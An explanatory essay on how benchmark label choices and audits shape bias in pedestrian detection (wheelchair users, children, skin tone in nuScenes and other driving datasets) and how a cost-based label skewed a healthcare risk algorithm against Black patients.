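The reason Caesar and colleagues give is that some classes have only a handful of annotations. They don't say why this matters, but the usual concern, which is justified here, is that a score based on a few hundred examples is unstable. The validation recordings contain about 18 percent of the frames in the table. If wheelchair boxes are spread evenly, about 90 of them are in those recordings, and they could show just three people. A detector that missed one of the three would lose a third of its recall, perhaps because one street was badly lit.

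That noise would affect the overall score. With wheelchair users as an eleventh class, a 30-point swing in their AP would move the average by 2.7 points. Ma and colleagues beat the best earlier method on their own version of the benchmark by 2.4 points, so results for three people could change which detector ranks higher, making the ranking unreliable.

This is a good argument for keeping wheelchair users out of the average, but not for training detectors to treat them as background or leaving their results unreported. The organisers could have published a separate score with the number of people it was based on. Fong and colleagues explain that the team wanted a single leaderboard for each task because separate ones had let researchers choose the class that made their results look best. The breakdowns by class and distance, which they say are kept out of the main metric and the default view,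 could have included a wheelchair score.

The short list also carried over to other tasks. For tracking, which means following the same object from frame to frame, Caesar and colleagues also dropped barriers, traffic cones and construction vehicles because they mostly stand still. In a later extension of nuScenes, annotators gave every laser point one of up to 32 labels, but the official evaluation uses 16, ten of them for objects such as cars and pedestrians. The researchers who built the extension had access to every wheelchair label.

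### Bringing the rare classes back

Peri and colleagues called benchmarks that score only a few common classes "flawed", and proposed a task called long-tailed 3D detection. A long-tailed dataset has a few very common classes and many rare ones. They retrained existing detectors on the nuScenes classes that the benchmark had merged or removed. Ma and colleagues continued this work and later updated their paper to include detectors from 2026.

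Both papers use 18 classes. Combining the two kinds of bus, and ambulances with police cars, reduces the original 23 to 21, and bicycle racks, animals and wheelchairs are left out. The benchmark was designed to restore rare classes, and Ma and colleagues describe their evaluation as covering "all annotated classes". It includes personal mobility devices, which have fewer boxes than wheelchairs, but omits wheelchair users.

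For the classes it does include, the results are stark. CCF, a detector from 2026 that combines cameras and lidar, has an average AP of 79.8 on classes with more than 50,000 examples and 9.2 on those with fewer than 5,000. CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, scored 0.1 on both children and strollers when Ma and colleagues retrained it. They then improved it in steps, each added to the one before:

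| CenterPoint version | Adult | Construction worker | Child | Stroller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on 18 classes | 81.2 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One shared output stage | 86.3 | 22.2 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Labels at three levels | 86.9 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 8.7 |
| Late fusion with a camera detector | 89.2 | 63.9 | 32.1 | 45.4 |

The original design sorts classes into groups of similar shape and gives each group its own output stage. Within a group, a confident detection suppresses any weaker one that overlaps it. Rare classes tend to get lower confidence scores, so a false "adult" detection can suppress a correct "child" detection. Ma and colleagues gave all classes a shared output stage and let detections suppress only others of their own class. They then trained the detector to predict three labels for each object, such as "child", "pedestrian" and "object", so that rare classes could benefit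 from what the detector learned about common ones.

Most of the gain came from late fusion, which combines the finished outputs of two detectors. Lidar measures position well, but even people struggle to find a stroller in a cloud of laser points. A camera detector is better at recognition. The method projects each lidar detection onto the image and looks for a camera detection that overlaps it. If the two disagree about the class, it keeps the lidar's position and the camera's class. It lowers the score of any lidar detection that has no camera match. It discards camera detections that have no lidar match, so it can't recover anyone the lidar detector missed.

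Part of the improvement came from training the camera detector on additional labelled images, which raised the average for the rarest classes from 16.9 to 23.5. When Ma and colleagues replaced the camera detector's output with the true labels, the average reached 73.6. This suggests that the lidar detector had located most of the rare objects but often misclassified them.

Late fusion still detects distant children poorly. Its score for children is 37.0 within 30 metres of the car and 1.5 beyond that, while its score for adults beyond 30 metres is 63.9. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 30 metres in just over two seconds.

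Bicycles, by comparison, have been in the benchmark from the start. In the original tests by Caesar and colleagues, PointPillars scored 1.1 on bicycles and a camera-based detector scored 24.5. The late-fusion method scores 77.3. Researchers had a reason to work on bicycles because every gain raised their position on the leaderboard, but they also had at least five times as many bicycle boxes as child boxes to train on. This comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the higher score.

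### Missed, or called an adult?

An AP of 0.1 for children could mean that CenterPoint misses them, or that it detects them but labels them as adults. Ma and colleagues argue that the second mistake is much less dangerous, so they use a hierarchical version of AP that penalizes mistakes between related classes less.

The metric has three levels. At level 0, which is the standard metric, a detection counts as false unless it matches a box of its own class. At level 1, a detection that matches a box of a related class is ignored. For example, labelling a child as an adult no longer lowers the score for adults. At level 2, a detection that matches any labelled object is ignored. The late-fusion method's score for children rises from 32.1 at level 0 to 44.7 at level 1 and 44.9 at level 2, so most of the ignored mistakes are confusions with other kinds of pedestrian.

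This is weak partial credit. Calling a child an adult no longer lowers the score for adults, but the child still counts as missed in the score for children. CenterPoint's score for children is 0.1 at all three levels, as we would expect whether it overlooked the children or called them all adults.

A further analysis by Ma and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation. They counted which classes the detector confused, using only detections within two metres of a labelled object. The detector most often mistook rare classes for the most common class in their group, which for pedestrians is adults. The count leaves out objects with no detection nearby, so it doesn't measure how many children the detector missed.

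The most useful figure for safety would be the share of children that a detector identifies as any kind of person. Neither version of AP provides it, but anyone with the detector's output and the original labels could calculate it, both for children and for the 503 wheelchair boxes. The result may well show that detectors find most children, in which case the merged "pedestrian" class serves them better than a score of 0.1 suggests. A car using that class still couldn't distinguish children, who are more likely to run into the road, from other pedestrians.

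### What other driving datasets name

KITTI, released in 2012, has three classes for people: pedestrians, people sitting and cyclists. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023) lists these along with cars, vans, trucks and trams. Ma and colleagues count only three common classes in KITTI, probably because its main benchmark scores cars, pedestrians and cyclists. They give the same count for Waymo's open dataset and conclude that neither can support research on rare classes. The longer Waymo list mentioned earlier, which includes tree trunks and curbs, is for labelling individual laser points. Neither dataset has a separate class for wheelchair users, who are at best included in a broader one.

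Argoverse 2, released in 2021, goes furthest. Its class list includes wheelchairs, strollers and dogs, and Ma and colleagues evaluate detectors on 26 of its classes. Rare classes evidently don't prevent a team from publishing a long list, since this dataset is even more unbalanced than nuScenes. It has 2,500 examples of its most common class for each example of its rarest, compared with 1,670 in the 18-class version of nuScenes.

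Anyone who wants to know how many wheelchair users appear in KITTI has to look through the images again and record them by hand.

### Counting who is in the pictures

Fernández Llorca and colleagues had five annotators record the age, sex, skin tone and means of transport of more than 90,000 people in six datasets, and note whether each person was part of a group. They included only people who took up at least 6,000 pixels, because smaller figures were too hard to judge. One of the datasets is nuImages, a collection of street photographs from the nuScenes team that uses the same class list as nuScenes.

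| Dataset | Wheelchair users (%) | Children (%) | Means of transport unknown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0 | 2.71 | 2.99 |
| Tsinghua-Daimler (mostly cyclists) | 0 | 0.32 | 1.99 |
| CityPersons | 0.05 | 2.34 | 3.94 |
| EuroCity Persons | 0.09 | 1.32 | 5.88 |
| BDD100K | 0.08 | 0.94 | 5.61 |
| nuImages | 0.04 | 0.95 | 2.03 |

At these percentages, the people the team planned to annotate across all six datasets would include about 60 wheelchair users out of 90,000. That would be very little data for training a detector to recognize wheelchair users.

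The figures for wheelchair users may be too low. In every dataset, there are far more people whose means of transport annotators could not identify than people recorded in wheelchairs. In EuroCity Persons there are 65 times as many, so if just one in 65 of the unclear cases was a wheelchair user, the true figure would be double. The size limit could also exclude some wheelchair users, since a seated person takes up fewer pixels than a standing person at the same distance.

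The labels for children are shaky too. All five annotators labelled a sample of 5,400 people, and their average agreement on age was 94.7 percent. That sounds high, but almost everyone in the sample was an adult, so annotators who chose labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed 90.9 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.947 − 0.909) / (1 − 0.909) ≈ 0.42

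Here P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By one common guideline, which the team calls arbitrary, 0.42 is near the bottom of the "fair to good" range. Annotators were to mark someone as a child only if this was clear, up to an age of about 12, which would have put many teenagers in the adult category. For means of transport, where the difference is easier to see, kappa was 0.84.

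So splitting a merged class takes labour, and annotators also have to agree on where one category ends and the next begins. The images may not contain enough detail to tell. Ma and colleagues suggest that their scores on children were low for a similar reason, because in a photograph a small child nearby can look like a tall adult far away.

### Datasets built around mobility aids

Two datasets from 2026 focus on people whom the driving datasets barely include. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) presents more than 28,000 images with nine categories of pedestrian, including people with canes, walkers and wheelchairs. When someone was pushing an occupied wheelchair, annotators labelled the pair as a group and each person separately.

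The researchers trained seven detectors on these images. The best score was 72.2 for wheelchair users and 44.1 for pedestrians without a mobility aid. Cane users were the hardest to detect, with a best score of 14.0. A cane is thin and difficult to see, and the detectors often confused cane users with other pedestrians. That mistake may be harmless for avoiding a collision, but a car that predicts an ordinary walking speed could underestimate how long a cane user needs to clear the road.

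The wheelchair result suggests that a detector can easily recognise wheelchair users when it has enough labelled examples. This helps anyone who adds the category, but it also makes leaving the category out riskier. As the arithmetic for partial coverage showed, a detector can learn to suppress detections of a group only if it can tell that group apart.

The scores probably overstate how well these detectors would work in a car. Liu and colleagues filmed in a university car park from a pole four metres high. Graduate students acted as users of mobility aids, sharing three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. The detectors were trained and tested on recordings of this same equipment, all made on one day. Partial occlusion, which is routine on a street with parked cars, reduced the best detector's overall score from 56.0 to 13.4.

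In their review of earlier work, Liu and colleagues list nuScenes among the driving datasets that do not distinguish people with mobility aids from other pedestrians. The nuScenes benchmark does not make this distinction, but the dataset's annotations have had a wheelchair class since their release. When a benchmark drops a category, even specialists may believe that nobody labelled it.

The category "wheelchair" itself merges different kinds of chair. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) collected 467 photographs and labelled each chair as manual or powered in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification in Accessible Automated Vehicle Applications*. They aim to help a robotaxi prepare for a passenger, which is a separate problem from avoiding collisions. The type of chair matters because powered chairs are usually larger and heavier and may need different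 fastenings.

They trained four models on other images and tested them on 194 of the photographs. Every model recognised powered chairs less often than manual ones. The best model recognised 94.8 percent of the manual chairs and 83.7 percent of the powered ones. Its overall accuracy rose from 92.1 to 98.0 percent when it could decline to answer on the 30 percent of photographs where it was least confident. A robotaxi could refer the declined cases to a person or wait for a better camera angle.

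Combining the two datasets was difficult. Ahmed and colleagues had planned to use 75 images from PMMA, but excluded them because PMMA's "self-propelled" category included some chairs that looked powered to their own annotators. They also excluded 116 photographs for showing children. This may have been a sensible precaution with pictures taken from the web, but it left the wheelchair dataset with few or no children.

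### What the companies label

Public benchmarks do not show which categories companies use privately. nuTonomy, the robotaxi company that created nuScenes and later became Motional, may have trained its own cars on the full list of 23 classes, or on a longer one. A company that drives millions of kilometres can search its recordings for wheelchair users until it has thousands of examples, and then the argument about unstable scores no longer applies.

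Outsiders have few ways to check the annotations. Fong and colleagues note that companies usually pay an outside firm for annotation and that these firms don't reveal how they check their work, and say this was also true of nuScenes. The benchmark affects real cars indirectly, through the methods researchers develop and test on it. If a method loses accuracy on wheelchair users, the standard nuScenes score won't show it, and a company that adopts the method will find out only if its own tests include wheelchair users.

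## How unequal is detection among people who do have a label?

Detectors miss children far more often than adults, even when both are labelled as pedestrians. The evidence on skin tone is mixed, and the gaps between men and women are small. These findings come from audits in which researchers group the labelled people in a set of images and compare how well detectors find each group.

### The first audits

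*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared pedestrian detection by skin tone. It used BDD100K, a large set of American street images whose most specific label for a pedestrian is "person", so the researchers had to add skin-tone labels. They grouped people as lighter-skinned or darker-skinned using the Fitzpatrick scale, which describes how easily skin burns. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each cropped picture, and a label counted if two of them agreed. The same annotator sometimes judged a small figure differently on different occasions, so the researchers kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels. This left 3,513 labelled people in the training images, 789 of them darker-skinned. The researchers labelled the validation images themselves and ran their main tests on the 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in them.

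Eight detectors had an average precision (AP) of 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people when a detection had to overlap the labelled box by 75 percent. When 50 percent was enough, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. An inaccurate box can, for example, mislead software that estimates a person's distance from the height of the box, but it is much less dangerous than missing the person.

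*FACET* (2023), a dataset built for fairness tests, shows a similar pattern across ten skin tones. With the looser overlap, a detector found 99.0 percent of people with the lightest skin and 98.2 percent of those with the darkest. With the stricter overlap, it found 93.3 and 90.1 percent. The first gap is only 0.8 percentage points, but it means that the detector missed people with the darkest skin 80 percent more often (1.8 percent versus 1.0 percent).

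One hundred people is a small sample. Wilson and colleagues calculated that their estimate for the darker-skinned group was accurate only to within 17 points, and that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. They were somewhat reassured because the gap appeared in every model they tried. But all eight detectors were tested on the same 100 people, so the same few difficult photographs could cause errors in all of them.

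The first audit by age has the same weakness. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled the 589 people in the test images of INRIA, an older collection of city photographs. The best 24 of 33 detectors all missed children more often than adults, by an average of 7 percentage points. Only 7 percent of the sample, about 41 people, were children, so the gap amounts to about three children. Brandão found the age difference statistically significant, but the test compared scores across detectors and did not account for chance in which children were photographed. The detectors missed women about one percentage point more often than men, but this difference was not significant.

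### Children in four driving datasets

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) provided much stronger evidence for the finding about children in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, later published as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from CityPersons, BDD100K, and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons. Two annotators labelled 16,070 people by gender and 20,115 by age, and a third person helped settle disagreements. The 3,513 skin-tone labels already existed, and their number and split exactly match those of Wilson and colleagues.

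The table shows the percentage of each group that each detector missed. The first four detectors recognise many kinds of object, and the other four specialise in pedestrians.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6 | 42.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4 | 44.3 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 26.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1 | 26.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
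| ALFNet | 36.6 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| CSP | 37.7 | 50.4 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| MGAN | 33.6 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| Average | 23.8 | 43.9 | 30.2 | 29.7 |

The average miss rate for children was 20.14 percentage points higher than for adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. With 591 children in the sample, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

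The most accurate detectors also had the largest relative gaps between children and adults. Faster R-CNN was five times as likely to miss a child as an adult, while CSP was 1.3 times as likely. An engineer should still prefer Faster R-CNN, because it missed about half as many children as CSP. Likewise, the best detector in Brandão's audit missed children at nearly twice the rate of adults but still found more children than the runner-up did.

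The overall gap is smaller than both the daytime gap (22.45 points) and the nighttime gap (25.48 points) because the adults and children appeared in different conditions. The averages imply that about 26 percent of the adults but only 12 percent of the children were in night images, where detectors miss more people of every age. This raises the adults' overall miss rate more than the children's, which hides part of the age gap. Li and colleagues conclude that darkness widens the gap, but the night images contain only about 71 children, so the margin of error is about 11 points, far more than the 3-point increase.

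The way the pedestrians were selected probably hides some of the gap too. Li and colleagues kept only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them. A child 1.1 metres tall has to be about a third closer to the camera than a 1.7-metre adult to appear 50 pixels tall. The children in the sample were therefore probably closer on average, which should have made them easier to detect.

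As Brandão points out, a car sees the same pedestrian in many images as it approaches, and many cars also have lidar. A miss rate of 44 percent therefore does not mean that a car would fail to notice 44 percent of children. The audits also tested research models rather than manufacturers' own detectors. Jie Zhang, who worked on the study with Li and colleagues, said that manufacturers don't release details of their detectors but usually build on the same open-source systems. Similar gaps in real cars are therefore plausible, but these audits did not measure them.

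### How a skin-tone gap disappeared

The first version of this study was titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* and reported a skin-tone gap of 7.52 points. A King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), gave the figure as "just over 7.5%". In the revised study the gap is 0.44 points, and the detectors miss lighter-skinned people slightly more often. The later abstracts emphasise age.

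The detectors behind the new average differ in which group they miss more often. All four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them. Three of the four specialised detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, but none of those differences was significant. A different mix of detectors could therefore produce an average gap in either direction.

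It is unclear why the result changed. The press release and the revised study both describe eight detectors and more than 8,000 images, so new photographs probably weren't the reason. A change in the detectors or in how the team counted detections seems more likely. The revised result also agrees with the earlier audit. Li and colleagues count a person as found at 50 percent overlap, and Wilson and colleagues had also found almost no gap at that threshold.

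The old figure persisted partly because a press release can stay unchanged after researchers replace the online draft it describes. In September 2025, the King's College London page still gave the figure without a correction. It also attributed the disparity to training images containing more light-skinned people, although the researchers had tested finished detectors and had not varied the training data. The page stated that the bias against darker-skinned pedestrians grew in low light, but in the revised results for night images, detectors missed 47.2 percent of lighter-skinned people and 44.0 percent of darker-skinned people.

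The audit by Wilson and colleagues found that precision was 2.8 points lower on darker-skinned people across all times of day. At night, the detector scored higher on darker-skinned people, although there were only 15 of them. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) wrongly cites the audit for 2.8 percent lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light.

### Legs, elbows and simulated streets

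Khoshkdahan and colleagues found gaps between groups that earlier audits had not considered. They used a version of EuroCity Persons in which annotators had marked 17 points on each body, such as knees and wrists. They used software to compute from these points whether a person's legs were together and whether an elbow was bent. The annotations already included the direction each person faced. This gave the team 194,909 pedestrians without new labelling by hand. They tested eight detectors, including versions of YOLOv12, a general detector from 2025.

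With detections counted only if they scored at least 0.25, the average miss rate was 6.8 points higher for people with their legs together and 4.9 points higher for people with straight elbows. Detectors missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front (by 3.0 points) or the back (by 6.3 points). The differences for leg position and side views matter on the road because people waiting at a kerb often stand with their legs together, and people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on. Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, while hiding a part of the head raised it by 4.7 points.

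The gaps depend heavily on the score threshold. When every detection counted, however low its score, the larger YOLOv12 model missed 5.5 percent of people, and the gap for legs was 4.6 points. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 27.5 percent, and the gap was 14.8 points. The detector had located most of the additional people it missed, but scored them below the threshold. The earlier arithmetic for partly labelled groups showed the same pattern, but here missing labels need not be the cause.

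Training a small YOLOv12 model further on pedestrian images cut its gap for legs from 11.4 to 5.4 points. Khoshkdahan and colleagues report that this made detection fairer for most attributes, but the gap between side and back views grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points.

In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tested detection on real photographs from *FACET* and then in CARLA, a driving simulator that, unlike photographs, can show the same person on the same street with a different skin tone or a smaller body. On the photographs, their detector did best on people with the lightest skin and worst on people with the darkest. When they kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, the order reversed on every measure except the detector's confidence in its correct detections. They suggest that the mix of people in a scene affects detection, but the remaining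 photographs may also have differed in other ways, such as how crowded they were.

In the simulator, each run filled the streets with a single type of pedestrian in a single kind of weather. Gender and skin tone made little difference, but the detector consistently did worse on child-sized bodies. When pedestrians were near the car, it detected small and large bodies with equal confidence. The result for skin tone is limited because the comparison used one simulated person per skin tone, and clothes covered everything but the face and hands.

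### What causes the gaps?

Researchers usually suggest that detectors miss some groups more often because those groups have too few training examples, look small in the image, or appear in poor light. The label schema and the annotation guideline could also contribute. Comparing miss rates in existing photographs can't separate these causes, but some of the study designs do more to separate them.

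| Design | What it can isolate |
|---|---|
| Giving a group more weight in the loss (Wilson and colleagues) | The group's small influence on training, but not a lack of variety in its examples |
| Repeating the test on large figures only (Khoshkdahan and colleagues) | The effect of pose, with size largely removed |
| Comparing day and night (Wilson and colleagues; Li and colleagues) | Light, if the people and streets are otherwise similar |
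| Changing one feature in a simulator (Pathiraja and colleagues) | Body size, skin tone or weather, for the simulated people available |

Wilson and colleagues point out that a model has fewer examples of a rare group to learn from, and that the group also counts for less in the total loss. They tested the second effect by tripling the weight of darker-skinned people. Average precision at the stricter overlap threshold rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for that group, but also from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people, so the gap only narrowed from 6.3 to 5.1 points.

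A more direct test is to remove a group from the training data. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) did this with face detectors in *WIDER-FAIR*, after labelling the faces in 16,256 images by perceived ethnicity and sex. Detection was notably worse for Black faces, and removing Black people from training increased the disparity more than removing any other ethnic group. This is good evidence that training examples matter. It also suggests that detecting some groups depends more on having examples of them, though the result may not apply to detecting whole bodies on a street.

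Rarity can't explain every difference in detection. In the images that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, detectors missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent elbows, even though straight elbows were three times as common. The detectors had trained on other datasets, but straight arms are unlikely to be rare in those either.

Li and colleagues tried to rule out imbalance as the cause of the gap by repeating their test with only 80, 60, 40 or 20 percent of the adults. The gap hardly changed. But the detectors and the children were the same each time, so the children's miss rate could not change. The repeated tests show that the estimate for adults is stable, but not whether more children in the training data would help.

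**Small size** probably explains much of the detection gap for children. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small boxes, and the simulator results also suggest that size matters. Everyone in Liu and colleagues' mobility-aid dataset is a graduate student, which helps separate the effect of size from that of childhood. On this dataset, YOLOX scored 49.0 on large figures and 14.8 on the smallest. CenterNet, which has a different design, scored 45.0 and 46.9, so a detector doesn't have to be bad at small figures.

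**Low light.** Darkness makes everyone harder to detect, but little evidence suggests that it creates the skin-tone gap. Both comparisons of day and night found that detectors did worse on lighter-skinned people at night. Pathiraja and colleagues found that detectors performed about equally across skin tones in photographs that annotators had marked as dimly lit, and did better on lighter skin only in good light.

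Part of the gap in box accuracy could come from how annotators drew the boxes. Wilson and colleagues note that a "person" box in BDD100K often includes an umbrella or suitcase, while COCO, the dataset their eight detectors were trained on, labels those objects separately. A detector that boxes a woman without her suitcase could pass at 50 percent overlap and fail at 75. If the darker-skinned people in the sample carried more bags, detectors would score lower on them for that reason alone. In that case, the gap should be smaller for a detector trained on BDD100K's own boxes. One detector's gap was 9.5 points after training on COCO and 6.3 after training on BDD100K, but the sample is too small to confirm this explanation.

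None of these audits trained the same detector twice on the same images, once with children labeled "pedestrian" and once with children in their own class. Comparing the share of children each version detects as any kind of person would isolate the effect of the label categories.

### How rare groups escape an audit

Suppose a detector misses 10 percent of adults, and an audit includes so many adults that this figure is nearly exact. It also misses 60 of 200 children, or 30 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a share p measured on n people is

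1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.06

The gap is therefore 20 points, plus or minus about 6. If the detector misses 3 of 10 wheelchair users, the gap is again 20 points, but the margin grows to about 28 because the sample is so small. Even if the detector's true miss rate for wheelchair users were the same as for adults, it would miss three or more out of ten about 7 percent of the time, so the difference would not be statistically significant by the usual 5 percent standard.

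Ten is a realistic number, because at the rates Fernández Llorca and colleagues found in these datasets, the 20,115 people whom Li and colleagues labelled by age would include about 15 wheelchair users. Finding 200 would mean labelling about 260,000 people, more than even Khoshkdahan and colleagues had. Searching for wheelchair users deliberately would take less work, but someone has to decide in advance to look for them.

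### Auditors choose the groups

Every audit needed labels that the original dataset lacked, so each one measures only the groups its researchers thought to name. Later studies can inherit these choices. Wilson and colleagues sorted pedestrians into two skin-tone groups in 2019, and Li and colleagues reused the labels four years later. Deriving groups from body points takes less work, but researchers still had to decide which points to compare, such as elbows.

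*FACET* shows how the result for a broad group can hide a worse result for a narrower one. A detector found 98.3 percent of "younger" people, slightly more than the 98.0 percent it found in the middle age group. It could still miss children more often if most of the "younger" people were young adults.

Li and colleagues encourage others to label disability but didn't do so themselves because, they say, annotators can't identify it consistently in images from a car. That is true of many disabilities, but a wheelchair is usually visible, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues' annotators agreed well on means of transport.

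A simulator could make up for the shortage of real wheelchair users. Liu and colleagues mention X-World, a simulated environment that already includes wheelchairs and canes. Researchers could place the same simulated person on the same street thousands of times, both standing and in a wheelchair.

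## What if the label measures the wrong thing?

Many American health systems choose patients for extra care with software that predicts how much each patient will cost. Insurance claims record costs precisely, while need is hard to measure. Using cost as a substitute for need can direct care to the wrong patients.

### Two sources of error

Let w be a patient's need, y the label and ŷ the model's prediction, all on the same scale. Then

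ŷ − w = (ŷ − y) + (y − w)

The first bracket is the model's error on the label, which more data or a better model can reduce. The second is the gap between the label and the patient's need. It does not contain ŷ, so improving the model doesn't change it. Ordinary tests compare ŷ with y, so they can't detect it.

The equation also holds for group averages. In the hospital records described below, Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Suppose an analyst measures a patient's need as the average yearly cost of white patients with the same number of illnesses. A model that predicted every patient's cost perfectly would have no error in the first bracket, but it would still understate Black patients' need by about $1,801 a year on average.

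The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a British government system for detecting welfare fraud. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the label recorded whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. A model trained on that label can become very good at predicting inaccuracies without getting any better at finding fraud. The same problem can affect chatbots when raters' preferences stand in for people's interests.

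### Predicting cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used pieces of software for choosing patients for extra care. The software takes a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and predicts their total medical spending in the following year. It does not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

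Outside researchers can rarely see what a commercial algorithm predicts or check its scores against medical records, but this team could do both for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Black and white patients with the same score had about the same medical costs in the following year ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score), so an audit against the cost label would have found little bias. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

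Both findings can be true because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers suggest several reasons. Even insured patients may lack transport or time off work, and some doctors may treat Black patients differently. They also cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors. The patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care if their doctor was Black.

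Cost was still a defensible label. The programme exists partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten of the most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

### What a different label changed

The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Obermeyer and colleagues got this figure by simulating a selection with no racial gap in health, not by changing the label. They compared white patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient was sicker, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation uses illnesses from the year that the score was supposed to predict, which no algorithm could have known in advance.

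To test the label, the team trained three new models on the same records with the same method, changing only the label. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black patients (%) | Share of all costs (%) | Share of avoidable costs (%) | Share of chronic illnesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
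| Total cost | 14.1 | 16.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0 | 14.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7 | 12.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. (The 14.1 percent is lower than the commercial model's 17.7 percent because it comes from the team's own model.) The patients selected by predicted illness accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs as those selected by predicted total cost. A hospital that wants to prevent expensive emergencies would therefore lose very little by predicting illness instead of total cost, and would do better by predicting avoidable cost.

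Doctors' judgement did not make up for the label. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The researchers began working with the company to include such improvements in a later version.

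### Later tests on the same records

The team also released a synthetic copy of the hospital's data, which other researchers have used to test the finding further. Their studies show more about how the wrong label causes harm, but they are not independent replications because all their data derive from one hospital's patients.

A model that predicts the label more accurately can be worse at identifying need. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict patients' costs. One used 150 facts about each patient, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. However many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and more Black patients.

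They explain this with an example from policing. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of offences. That person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime. In the equation, the model's error had been cancelling part of the label's error, and adding the neighbourhood removed that cancellation.

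A score can be accurate on average and still understate one group's illness more than another's. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic illnesses. The predictions averaged 1.35 per patient, close to the true average of 1.36, but they understated Black patients' illnesses by 0.65 more than white patients'. Part of this gap arose because the score understated illness for everyone with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, a group that included 49 percent of Black patients' records and 33 percent of white patients'. Within that group, it also understated Black patients' illnesses by 0.61 more than white patients'.

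Modenesi and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their label, which was cost for one and illness for the other. Using illness reduced the racial gap by 0.47 illnesses, to 0.13. The cost model also overstated women's illnesses by 0.73 more than men's, which an audit of race alone would not have shown. The illness model had no detectable gap between women and men.

Some of this work has become practical advice, such as *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022), which was written for hospital models and includes a check of whether the prediction target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. Comparing labels may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of those available, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels.

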